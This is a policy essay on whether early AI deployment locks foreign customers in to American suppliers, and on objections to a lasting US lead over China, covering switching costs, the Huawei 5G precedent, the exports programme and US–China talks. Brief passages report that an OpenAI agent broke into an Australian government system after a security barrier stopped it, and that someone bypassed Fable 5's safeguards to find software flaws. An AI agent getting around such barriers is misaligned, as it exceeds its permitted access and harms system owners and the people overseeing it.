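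In the model, buyers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies improve as more people use them. To a buyer who prefers A, they are worth:

- A: *a* + *r* × (number of earlier A buyers)
- B: *b* + *r* × (number of earlier B buyers)

Here *a* is larger than *b*, and *r* is the value that each earlier buyer adds. A buyer who prefers A will still choose B if B is more than (*a* − *b*) / *r* buyers ahead. Buyers who prefer B will likewise choose A if A is far enough ahead. Once either product has a large enough lead, every new buyer chooses it and its lead keeps growing.

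Suppose a market locks in to technology A or B once either is ten buyers ahead. If they start level, each has a 50% chance of winning. If a government signs up five customers for A in advance, A needs to gain only five more on B, while B needs to gain 15 on A, so A's chance rises to 75%. Acting later is much harder. Arthur found that a small subsidy for the losing technology would achieve nothing once the market had locked in.

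But the result depends on each new user making the technology better for the next. If the gains from extra users run out, both technologies can share the market. Nvidia's chips fit the theory well, because every programmer who writes code for them makes them more useful to others. AI models fit it less well, because a company gains little from another company using the same model.

Arthur's buyers also choose only once, whereas an AI customer can change its mind. Economists call what it would lose by doing so a switching cost. Klemperer (2004), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that these costs arise when a customer has invested in something that works only with its current seller, such as training staff to use its software. A customer is locked in if

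switching cost > *T* × (yearly saving on price + yearly value of better quality)

where *T* is the number of years over which the customer compares the two products. If the rival's product is worse, the quality term is negative.

Sellers often charge little at first and more once customers are locked in. Klemperer points out that this can help a newcomer, because a seller with many locked-in customers has a reason to keep its prices high, which lets the newcomer undercut it for buyers who haven't chosen yet. Early deployment would therefore help American companies keep existing customers more than win new ones, and many companies in Asia, Africa and Latin America have yet to choose a supplier.

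### Which parts of an AI system are hard to leave

The times in this table are rough and vary a lot between customers.

| Layer | What a customer has to do to leave | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and their software | Rewrite and retest code that depends on the chipmaker's software | Months to years |
| Data centres | Replace the chips, networking and sometimes the cooling | Years |
| Cloud contracts | Move data, rebuild security settings and wait for the contract to end | Months to years |
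| Models reached over the internet | Send requests to a different address and retest the results | A day to a few weeks |
| Applications | Retrain staff, transfer records and reconnect other software | Months |

A developer can replace the model in an application without most users noticing, so the application can keep its customers after the switch. American business software could therefore do well abroad while running on Chinese models.

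Chinese companies are working to make it easier to switch chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp worked on chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, on its release day. Tools such as TileLang also help programmers write code that runs on several companies' chips. If these tools work well, they will weaken Nvidia's hold on customers everywhere. For now, foreign customers have few Chinese chips to switch to, so Nvidia's sales abroad are weak evidence of lock-in. Those sales will be better evidence once Huawei has enough chips to export.

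### Two worked examples

Suppose a company buys 100 million output tokens a month from Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, a million output tokens cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). The company would pay $5,000 a month for Fable 5 or $348 for V4 Pro. If two engineers can switch the company to V4 Pro in a day for $2,000, the saving of $4,652 a month covers that cost within two weeks.

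The company might still stay, because V4 Pro is a weaker model. If its extra mistakes cost more than $4,652 a month to fix, Fable 5 is the better buy. But then the company is staying for quality rather than because of lock-in, and it could leave for a better Chinese model. Switching costs would matter more if the company had built a complicated system of agents around Fable 5. If retesting that system cost $50,000, the savings from switching would take almost 11 months to cover it, and both developers would probably have released new models by then.

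Suppose a company in the Gulf bought $2 billion of American chips a year ago, and they last four years. A Chinese supplier offers chips that would do the same work for $200 million a year less. If the company switched now, it would give up three years of use of the American chips, worth $1.5 billion. It could sell them for perhaps $700 million, but new software, testing and lost business would cost it $400 million.

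- **Switching cost now:** $1.5 billion − $0.7 billion + $0.4 billion = $1.2 billion
- **Saving over the next three years:** at most $600 million, and less if the replacement itself takes two years

The company stays with American chips. Three years later it has to buy new chips anyway, so switching costs only $400 million, while the saving over the new chips' four-year life is $800 million, and the company switches. It can usually keep the same building and power connection when it changes chipmaker. A data centre full of American chips therefore keeps its owner as a customer for about as long as the chips last, which is far longer than an AI model keeps a customer but much shorter than the decades the strategy is meant to cover.

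### What happened with Huawei and 5G

Mobile networks are the closest precedent, except that the early supplier was Chinese. By the late 2010s Huawei was the world's largest maker of network equipment, helped by low prices and large loans from Chinese state banks. Most early 5G networks relied on existing 4G equipment, and the two generations worked together best if they came from the same maker. An operator that already used Huawei's 4G equipment therefore had a strong reason to buy its 5G equipment too.

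Replacing Chinese equipment was slow and expensive. In July 2020 the British government told operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It estimated that its restrictions on Huawei would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. In the United States, Congress provided $1.9 billion to help mostly small, rural operators replace Chinese equipment, then had to add about $3 billion in 2024. Germany gave its operators until 2029 to replace some of Huawei's software.

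Still, all three governments decided to pay. They feared that China could use Huawei's equipment to spy on their networks or disrupt them, and a discount was unlikely to make up for that. American sanctions also cut Huawei off from advanced chips, which made British officials doubt the security of its future products. Many countries in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia kept using Huawei's equipment because it was cheap and they were less worried about China.

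The 5G case supports the claim that early deployment creates dependence, at least for equipment that engineers have to install. It also shows that a government will end that dependence if it stops trusting the supplier. Foreign governments could come to distrust the United States as an AI supplier in the same way.

### Chinese models on American chips

Chinese companies have spread their models abroad mainly by publishing the weights. By October 2025, developers had uploaded more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers' new open models accounted for about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 16% for American developers' models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model many times for testing while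 another downloads it once and serves millions of people.

Chinese models also lead in usage, at least among developers who shop around. Gordon reports that the four most-used models on OpenRouter in one week of June 2026 came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one service, so they can switch between them unusually easily. Large companies with long contracts probably switch less readily.

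Many of these Chinese models run on American hardware. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, November 2026) finds that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more than half of the cloud market. Nvidia helps customers run Chinese models on its chips. Feldgoise and colleagues call this a paradox, because every American data centre abroad gives Chinese models another place to run.

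Dependence on American chips therefore doesn't tie customers to American models. This is bad for OpenAI and Anthropic, which need revenue from models to pay for research. It is less clearly bad for the United States, because American companies still supply the chips and data centres even when China supplies the models. Chips and data centres are harder to replace than models, which customers can change in a day.

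China's hold on these users is weak for the same reason. A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it whatever Alibaba or Beijing decides, and can drop it as soon as a better model appears. Chinese developers earn some money from open models. Moonshot, for example, requires companies that serve Kimi K3 to negotiate terms once their annual sales exceed $20 million. But customers choose open models partly to avoid being locked in, so China can't easily turn the models' popularity into the kind of dependence that Huawei's equipment created.

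### The American exports programme

On 23 July 2025 President Trump ordered the government to promote "full-stack" AI packages abroad, which include chips, data, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program that October. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the program aims to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

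Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes a late and sometimes confused start to the program. Groups of companies could apply from April to June 2026, and the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) counts 78 applications. In *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026), an official says this was three times what the Commerce Department expected, and officials worry they have too few staff for the work.

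On 16 November the department named the first 33 packages in the scheme, which it had renamed the American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). Stan (2026) explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". The chosen groups also get faster reviews of export licences and priority for federal financing. From 30 November, companies could apply for help with a single deal without offering the whole stack. This is probably sensible, because a country that already has a data centre may want only software.

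Sixteen months after the president's order, the AI exports programme's main result was a list of things to sell. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that it could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Recent deals in Asia support their concern. In late 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies, while Google announced an investment of $15 billion in India and Microsoft announced one of $17.5 billion. All three deals came before the programme had accepted any applications.

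Public money would make more difference in poorer countries, where buyers struggle to borrow. Cheap loans helped Huawei win customers there. In December 2025 Congress raised the investment limit of the government's development bank, the US International Development Finance Corporation, from $60 billion to $205 billion. That limit also covers mines, ports, power stations and much else, so AI may get only a small part.

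The American government has used access to chips to bargain in the Gulf. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments to reassure Washington, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. G42's decision is good evidence that access to scarce chips can draw a customer away from China. But it also shows that a customer with enough money can leave an established supplier, so American companies could lose such customers if Huawei's chips improve.

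Washington also restricts some of the exports it is promoting. On the day the Commerce Department named the 33 packages, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported the department's new licensing rule for chip shipments. The rule covers Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, all large potential customers. Faster reviews for approved packages could reduce licensing delays, and the State Department's Pax Silica programme, described in *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (PYMNTS, 2026), may do the same for close allies.

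American open-weight models are another way to compete with cheap Chinese ones. The White House has encouraged them since July 2025, and OpenAI released two the following month. A good American open model would suit a customer that wants low prices and full control but distrusts China. It would also take sales from closed American models, so companies have less reason to release their best models openly.

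### The Fable 5 shutdown

Foreign customers learned in June 2026 that they could suddenly lose access to an American model. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

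Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a method that someone had used to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and find a few minor software flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the export controls at the end of June, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

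The shutdown lasted 19 days and probably did little direct damage, since nobody had built much on a three-day-old model. But it showed buyers that their access could be cut off. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) that almost nobody had taken that risk seriously before. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 around the same time, advertised its open model as one that nobody could take away, and its shares rose by more than 30% in a day.

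The episode shows why customers' dependence is hard to use as a source of power. It gives Washington influence only if Washington can threaten to cut customers off, but customers won't accept dependence unless they believe that won't happen. Each cut-off makes the next customer more careful. A restriction aimed at a real danger may still be worth the lost trust, but the shutdown had weak grounds if Anthropic was right that other models could do the same thing.

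The government could reduce the damage by promising allies a notice period, or by limiting restrictions to particular uses instead of whole nationalities. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that some European researchers would try to secure access through contracts and trade policy, while others want large joint investments in European AI. Governments are unlikely to give up the right to act in an emergency, so a contract would reduce the risk of losing access but not remove it.

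### Buyers who use both sides

Most European companies have not left American suppliers. In a survey that Birchall cites, 43% of organisations said cost and performance mattered more to them than keeping AI under national control. Europe also has few alternatives of its own. According to Respublica, American organisations produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese organisations 35, and European laboratories only a handful.

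Many large companies spread the risk instead. Siemens uses DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European models, and Renault works with models from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. A backup costs little compared with the losses it could prevent. Suppose a company would lose $50,000 for each day without its main model and expects a 10% chance each year of another 19-day shutdown. Its expected loss is $95,000 a year (0.1 × 19 × $50,000), so it should keep a second model tested and ready if that costs $20,000 a year.

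The company can keep buying most of its AI from an American supplier, so sales figures may hardly change. But once the second model is ready, the company can switch very easily, and the American supplier has to compete for its business again with every release. The shutdown may therefore have weakened lock-in even among customers who stayed.

Governments are making similar choices. On 3 June, nine days before the shutdown, the European Commission proposed measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology. According to Zach Meyers, a specialist in European regulation quoted in Raconteur, the proposed law on cloud computing and AI would directly affect only public buyers, and foreign companies could nearly always still sell to them if they protected European interests. South Korea is paying for a national competition to build Korean-language models, but it is also buying Nvidia's chips to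 run them. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences. Anthropic would then lose a customer, but the business would stay in the United States, so having several strong American suppliers protects America's position better than locking customers in to one.

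## Objections to seeking a lasting lead

Even if research, factories and early deployment all add to the American lead, premise 7 could still be false, because the lead's drawbacks might outweigh its benefits. Some critics doubt that being ahead brings much benefit. Others think trying to stay ahead makes both countries less safe.

### No finish line

Many people in Washington believe that the first country to build human-level AI will gain a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. In the Asia Society paper *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin objects that AI has no finish line and that rivals will replicate whatever the leader builds. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. In 2025 the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month.

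An advantage may also disappear before anyone uses it. Graylin reports that the Pentagon can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work, and that planners of recent operations against Iran reportedly used a Claude model that was 20 months old. If American approval takes 12 months, a rival that reaches the same capability six months after the United States but approves models in three months would have it in military use three months before American forces.

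Graylin's argument is strongest against the hope of a permanent advantage, which World Five already rules out. But a temporary lead can be worth paying for if the leader keeps renewing it. Suppose each year's advances in AI add $100 billion a year to American output. Getting every advance six months sooner would keep the country half a year's advances better off, which is worth $50 billion a year. Staying ahead would then justify up to $50 billion a year in extra spending, or more if it also brought military benefits.

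The benefit of a lead shrinks if American companies are slow to adopt new models. It also shrinks if China would publish its best models anyway, because Americans could then use Chinese advances immediately. But Graylin probably underestimates the lead, which he puts at two to three months, below most of the estimates from 2026.

### One technology among many

Ariel Levite and Athanasios Platias, in an essay published by Greece's Council for International Relations, accept that the United States is about six months ahead in AI but doubt that this amounts to a strategy. They think the United States is betting nearly everything on AI, while China is also investing in batteries, shipbuilding, biotechnology and much else. AI may help to design a better submarine, but it can't quickly build the shipyard. In their view, the United States won the Cold War because its economy and institutions kept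 producing new advantages as old ones faded, not because of any single breakthrough.

World Five's advice already reflects much of this, since it includes robotics, advanced manufacturing and wide adoption as well as better models. Sullivan's own programme also covers biotechnology and clean energy. Levite and Platias admit that China's approach risks wasted investment, overcapacity and political rigidity.

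But a long list of programmes provides little protection if they all depend on the same assumption. If five programmes each have a 50% chance of failing for unrelated reasons, all five will fail only about 3% of the time. If all five depend on AI meeting expectations, they could all fail half the time. Data centres, AI agents for research and AI-controlled robots share that dependence, while a magnet factory or a chemistry department would be useful even if AI disappointed. The objection also applies more to what the United States is doing than to what Sullivan proposes. American technology companies are spending record sums on AI while the House considers a deep cut to the National Science Foundation.

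### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state feel less safe. The second state responds, and both can end up spending more without being any safer. The political scientist John Herz introduced the term in 1950. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI fits the second condition well, because the same model can find a software flaw in order to fix it or to exploit it, and a data centre looks the same from outside in either case.

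A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of each side's response. Suppose the United States raises its spending by *X*. China then adds *c* dollars for every extra American dollar, and the United States adds *u* dollars for every extra Chinese dollar. If *c* × *u* is less than 1, spending settles at:

- extra American spending = *X* / (1 − *cu*)
- extra Chinese spending = *cX* / (1 − *cu*)

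The table starts from an American increase of $10 billion.

| Response to each extra dollar, both sides | Extra American spending | Extra Chinese spending | American advantage in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | None | $10 billion |
| 50 cents | $13.3 billion | $6.7 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 90 cents | $52.6 billion | $47.4 billion | $5.3 billion |
| One dollar | No limit | No limit | – |

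If superintelligence were within reach, both countries would have reason to match each other's spending, because the loser might never recover. One might even attack the other's data centres to stop it from finishing. With bounded AI, a country that falls behind can catch up later, so it has less reason to panic. Much of the spending also goes to things that threaten nobody, such as hospital software. The dilemma should therefore be milder in World Five, but it could last for decades, and cyberattacks would sustain it.

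However, Beijing will respond to what it believes about AI, and it may not believe that AI is bounded. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the state broadcaster CCTV reported the order to Chinese viewers. A Chinese official reading about America's "Super Intelligence Exports Program" would have little reason to think that Washington expected AI to level off. China's foreign ministry played down the change, saying that it respected the American wording and the technology was still developing (羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026)).

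Defenders of the strategy can reply that American restraint wouldn't reassure China enough to stop it from competing. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) argues that the contest is already under way and that the United States has no better feasible option than to win it. This is a good argument against stopping unilaterally, but the United States can still choose how to compete. Fixing flaws in American hospitals and power grids makes the country safer without threatening China, so it should provoke a weaker response than building tools to attack Chinese networks.

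### Racing and safety

Sullivan himself said at Harvard in October that perhaps the most important race was to avoid "a race to the bottom", in which the two countries are so intent on winning that neither takes the necessary steps on safety, The Harvard Crimson reported. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies raised a similar concern by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research.

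CNAS draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same danger, arguing that the United States should extend its lead as far as it can because near-equality with an uncooperative China would cause a race to the bottom. A large lead gives a country time to test its models thoroughly, which it may feel it lacks when it is barely ahead. CNAS also considers China's weak safety culture a greater danger than the lack of agreements, and thinks spreading American AI might do more for safety than limited deals with Beijing.

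The two views are compatible, because racing could be dangerous while it lasts and a large lead could be safer once someone has it. But CNAS's argument depends on the leader using its extra time for caution, and companies mostly make that decision. A national lead gives them time only if their domestic competitors slow down too. Suppose thorough testing takes five months and the United States is seven months ahead of China. The country has time to test, but if its best laboratory is only two months ahead of another American one, that laboratory would lose its lead if it tested and its rival did not.

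### How leaders have used their time

OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, when no competitor had a comparable model. In May 2024, American models were about 14 months ahead of Chinese ones, the largest lead Epoch AI has recorded. OpenAI released GPT-4o that month. Employees told the *Washington Post* that the company had squeezed its safety tests into about a week. OpenAI denied cutting corners. It launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, so it was probably thinking about an American competitor.

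There are better examples from 2026. Anthropic limited the first release of Mythos Preview, which gave defenders a head start. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September and published a second essay on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had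 prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and about a sixth of an eight-month one.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, welcomed Amodei's essay but thought it did not go far enough (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). One company's delay does little to slow the frontier if its competitors keep training.

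Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse.

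Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. No American lead is close to that long, so he would pause research and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. His argument concerns superintelligence, which World Five excludes. If the main danger is people misusing bounded AI, even a few months can help, as they did with Mythos Preview.

Laboratories have sometimes used a lead to be more cautious, but there is little evidence that a longer national lead makes them do so. The US government could make this caution more likely by requiring all American laboratories to complete the same tests, so that none fell behind its American rivals by being careful.

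### Where cooperation could help both countries

Graylin compares the contest to a stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag together, which feeds each of them for a month, or each can catch a hare alone, which lasts a week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If a hunter thinks the other will join the stag hunt with probability *p*, the stag is worth 4*p* weeks of food on average and the hare one week, so hunting the stag is better whenever *p* is above 25%. Talking can help a lot, because neither hunter gains by breaking a promise to hunt the stag.

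Graylin says that the United States is chasing the stag of superintelligence alone while China collects hares by using AI in its economy. This part of the comparison is weak, because American companies already earn far more from AI than Chinese ones do. The comparison works better for shared dangers. Neither government gains if a terrorist uses an AI model to design a pathogen, so both have reason to keep an agreement to prevent it. They have less reason to keep an agreement on weapons, because a country may gain by secretly building what its rival has given up. Graylin accepts that national security is closer to the weapons case.

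Open-weight models give the United States a reason to cooperate with China on misuse. Anthropic can limit who uses a dangerous ability in Claude. But if a Chinese company publishes a model with the same ability four months later, anyone can use it, and Anthropic's restriction has only delayed wider access by four months. A longer lead would lengthen the delay, but an agreement on what companies must test before publishing weights could protect people even after the lead ended.

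### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI regularly since 2023. The first five rows of the table come from CCTV, and the last from Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

| Date | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | San Francisco | Agreement to hold government talks on AI |
| May 2024 | Geneva | First talks, on risks and global governance |
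| November 2024 | Lima | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Agreement to hold government talks on AI |
| September 2026 | Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Humans should be involved in major military decisions that use AI |

The agreements of 2026 are short on detail. Neither side has explained how the Shenzhen pledge will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the incident channel was already running by early October. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that six weeks later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

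Two incidents that CCTV described suggest how such a channel could help. In June, an OpenAI agent that was collecting health data broke into an Australian government system after a security barrier stopped it. OpenAI noticed in August and told Australia on 10 September. In the other, which CNN reported, an American military analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. The armed forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the report. If the ship had been Chinese, a quick way to explain the mistake might have mattered a great deal.

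A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Still, a hotline costs almost nothing and doesn't require either side to give up an advantage.

More ambitious cooperation conflicts with seeking a lead. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, but he told CNBC that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Sharing test methods would probably do the United States little harm, because knowing how to detect a dangerous ability helps a rival much less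 than knowing how to build a better model. Agreeing on the pace of development would be harder, and Sullivan doesn't think China is ready for it, although he expects some kind of diplomacy eventually.

### How Chinese officials and scholars see it

Chinese officials rarely speak of a race. In November, China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, urged the two countries to make cooperation "the main line" and manage their differences properly (凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026). Beijing has called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). At the September summit, Xi Jinping said AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

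CCTV was more critical, describing the American push for military AI as a headlong rush with enormous unknown risks and comparing the danger to that of nuclear weapons. Its report quoted Pete Hegseth's promise to win the race with an "AI-first" force, but did not give China's own military AI programmes the same scrutiny.

Scholars at Fudan University, in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), credit the May summit with making discussion of AI more pragmatic. They use the official phrase for the relationship both leaders promised, constructive "strategic stability". In nuclear policy, strategic stability means that neither side has a reason to strike first, and the phrase suggests a relationship between equals. An American strategy of staying ahead for decades is hard to reconcile with such a relationship. Chinese officials have reason to speak of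 equality while China is behind, so their statements are weak evidence of what Beijing would do with a lead.

### Two leads of the same length

The objections apply more strongly to some ways of getting ahead than to others. For example, if both countries would otherwise be level at 100 points on a scale where the frontier rises by 14 points a year, the United States could gain a six-month lead of seven points in two ways. It could invest more and reach 107 while China stays at 100, or it could use restrictions to hold China at 93 while staying at 100 itself.

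| Objection | Lead won by investing | Lead won by hindering China |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages fade | Yes, but the skills and factories remain useful | Yes, and China may develop its own suppliers meanwhile |
| One technology is not a strategy | Only if the money all goes on AI | Yes, because hindering a rival builds nothing at home |
| The rival feels less safe | Somewhat, especially if the money goes on weapons | Strongly, although China has fewer means to respond |
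| Racing erodes safety | Yes, because dangerous abilities arrive sooner | Less, because the frontier advances no faster |
| Cooperation suffers | Less, since investment at home takes nothing from China | More, since Beijing may want the restrictions lifted first |

Investment isn't better in every respect. Reaching 107 points instead of 100 exposes the world six months earlier to any new dangers that come with the extra seven points. A government worried mainly about misuse could reasonably prefer the lead at 100 points, while one worried about productivity or Chinese retaliation should prefer the lead at 107.

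A lead gained through extra investment would also outlast the policy behind it better than one gained by restricting China's access to chips. If Washington stopped the investment, American companies would keep the laboratories and trained staff it had paid for. Chinese companies could order better chips the day after the restrictions were lifted, and the restrictions would not have made the United States any more capable.
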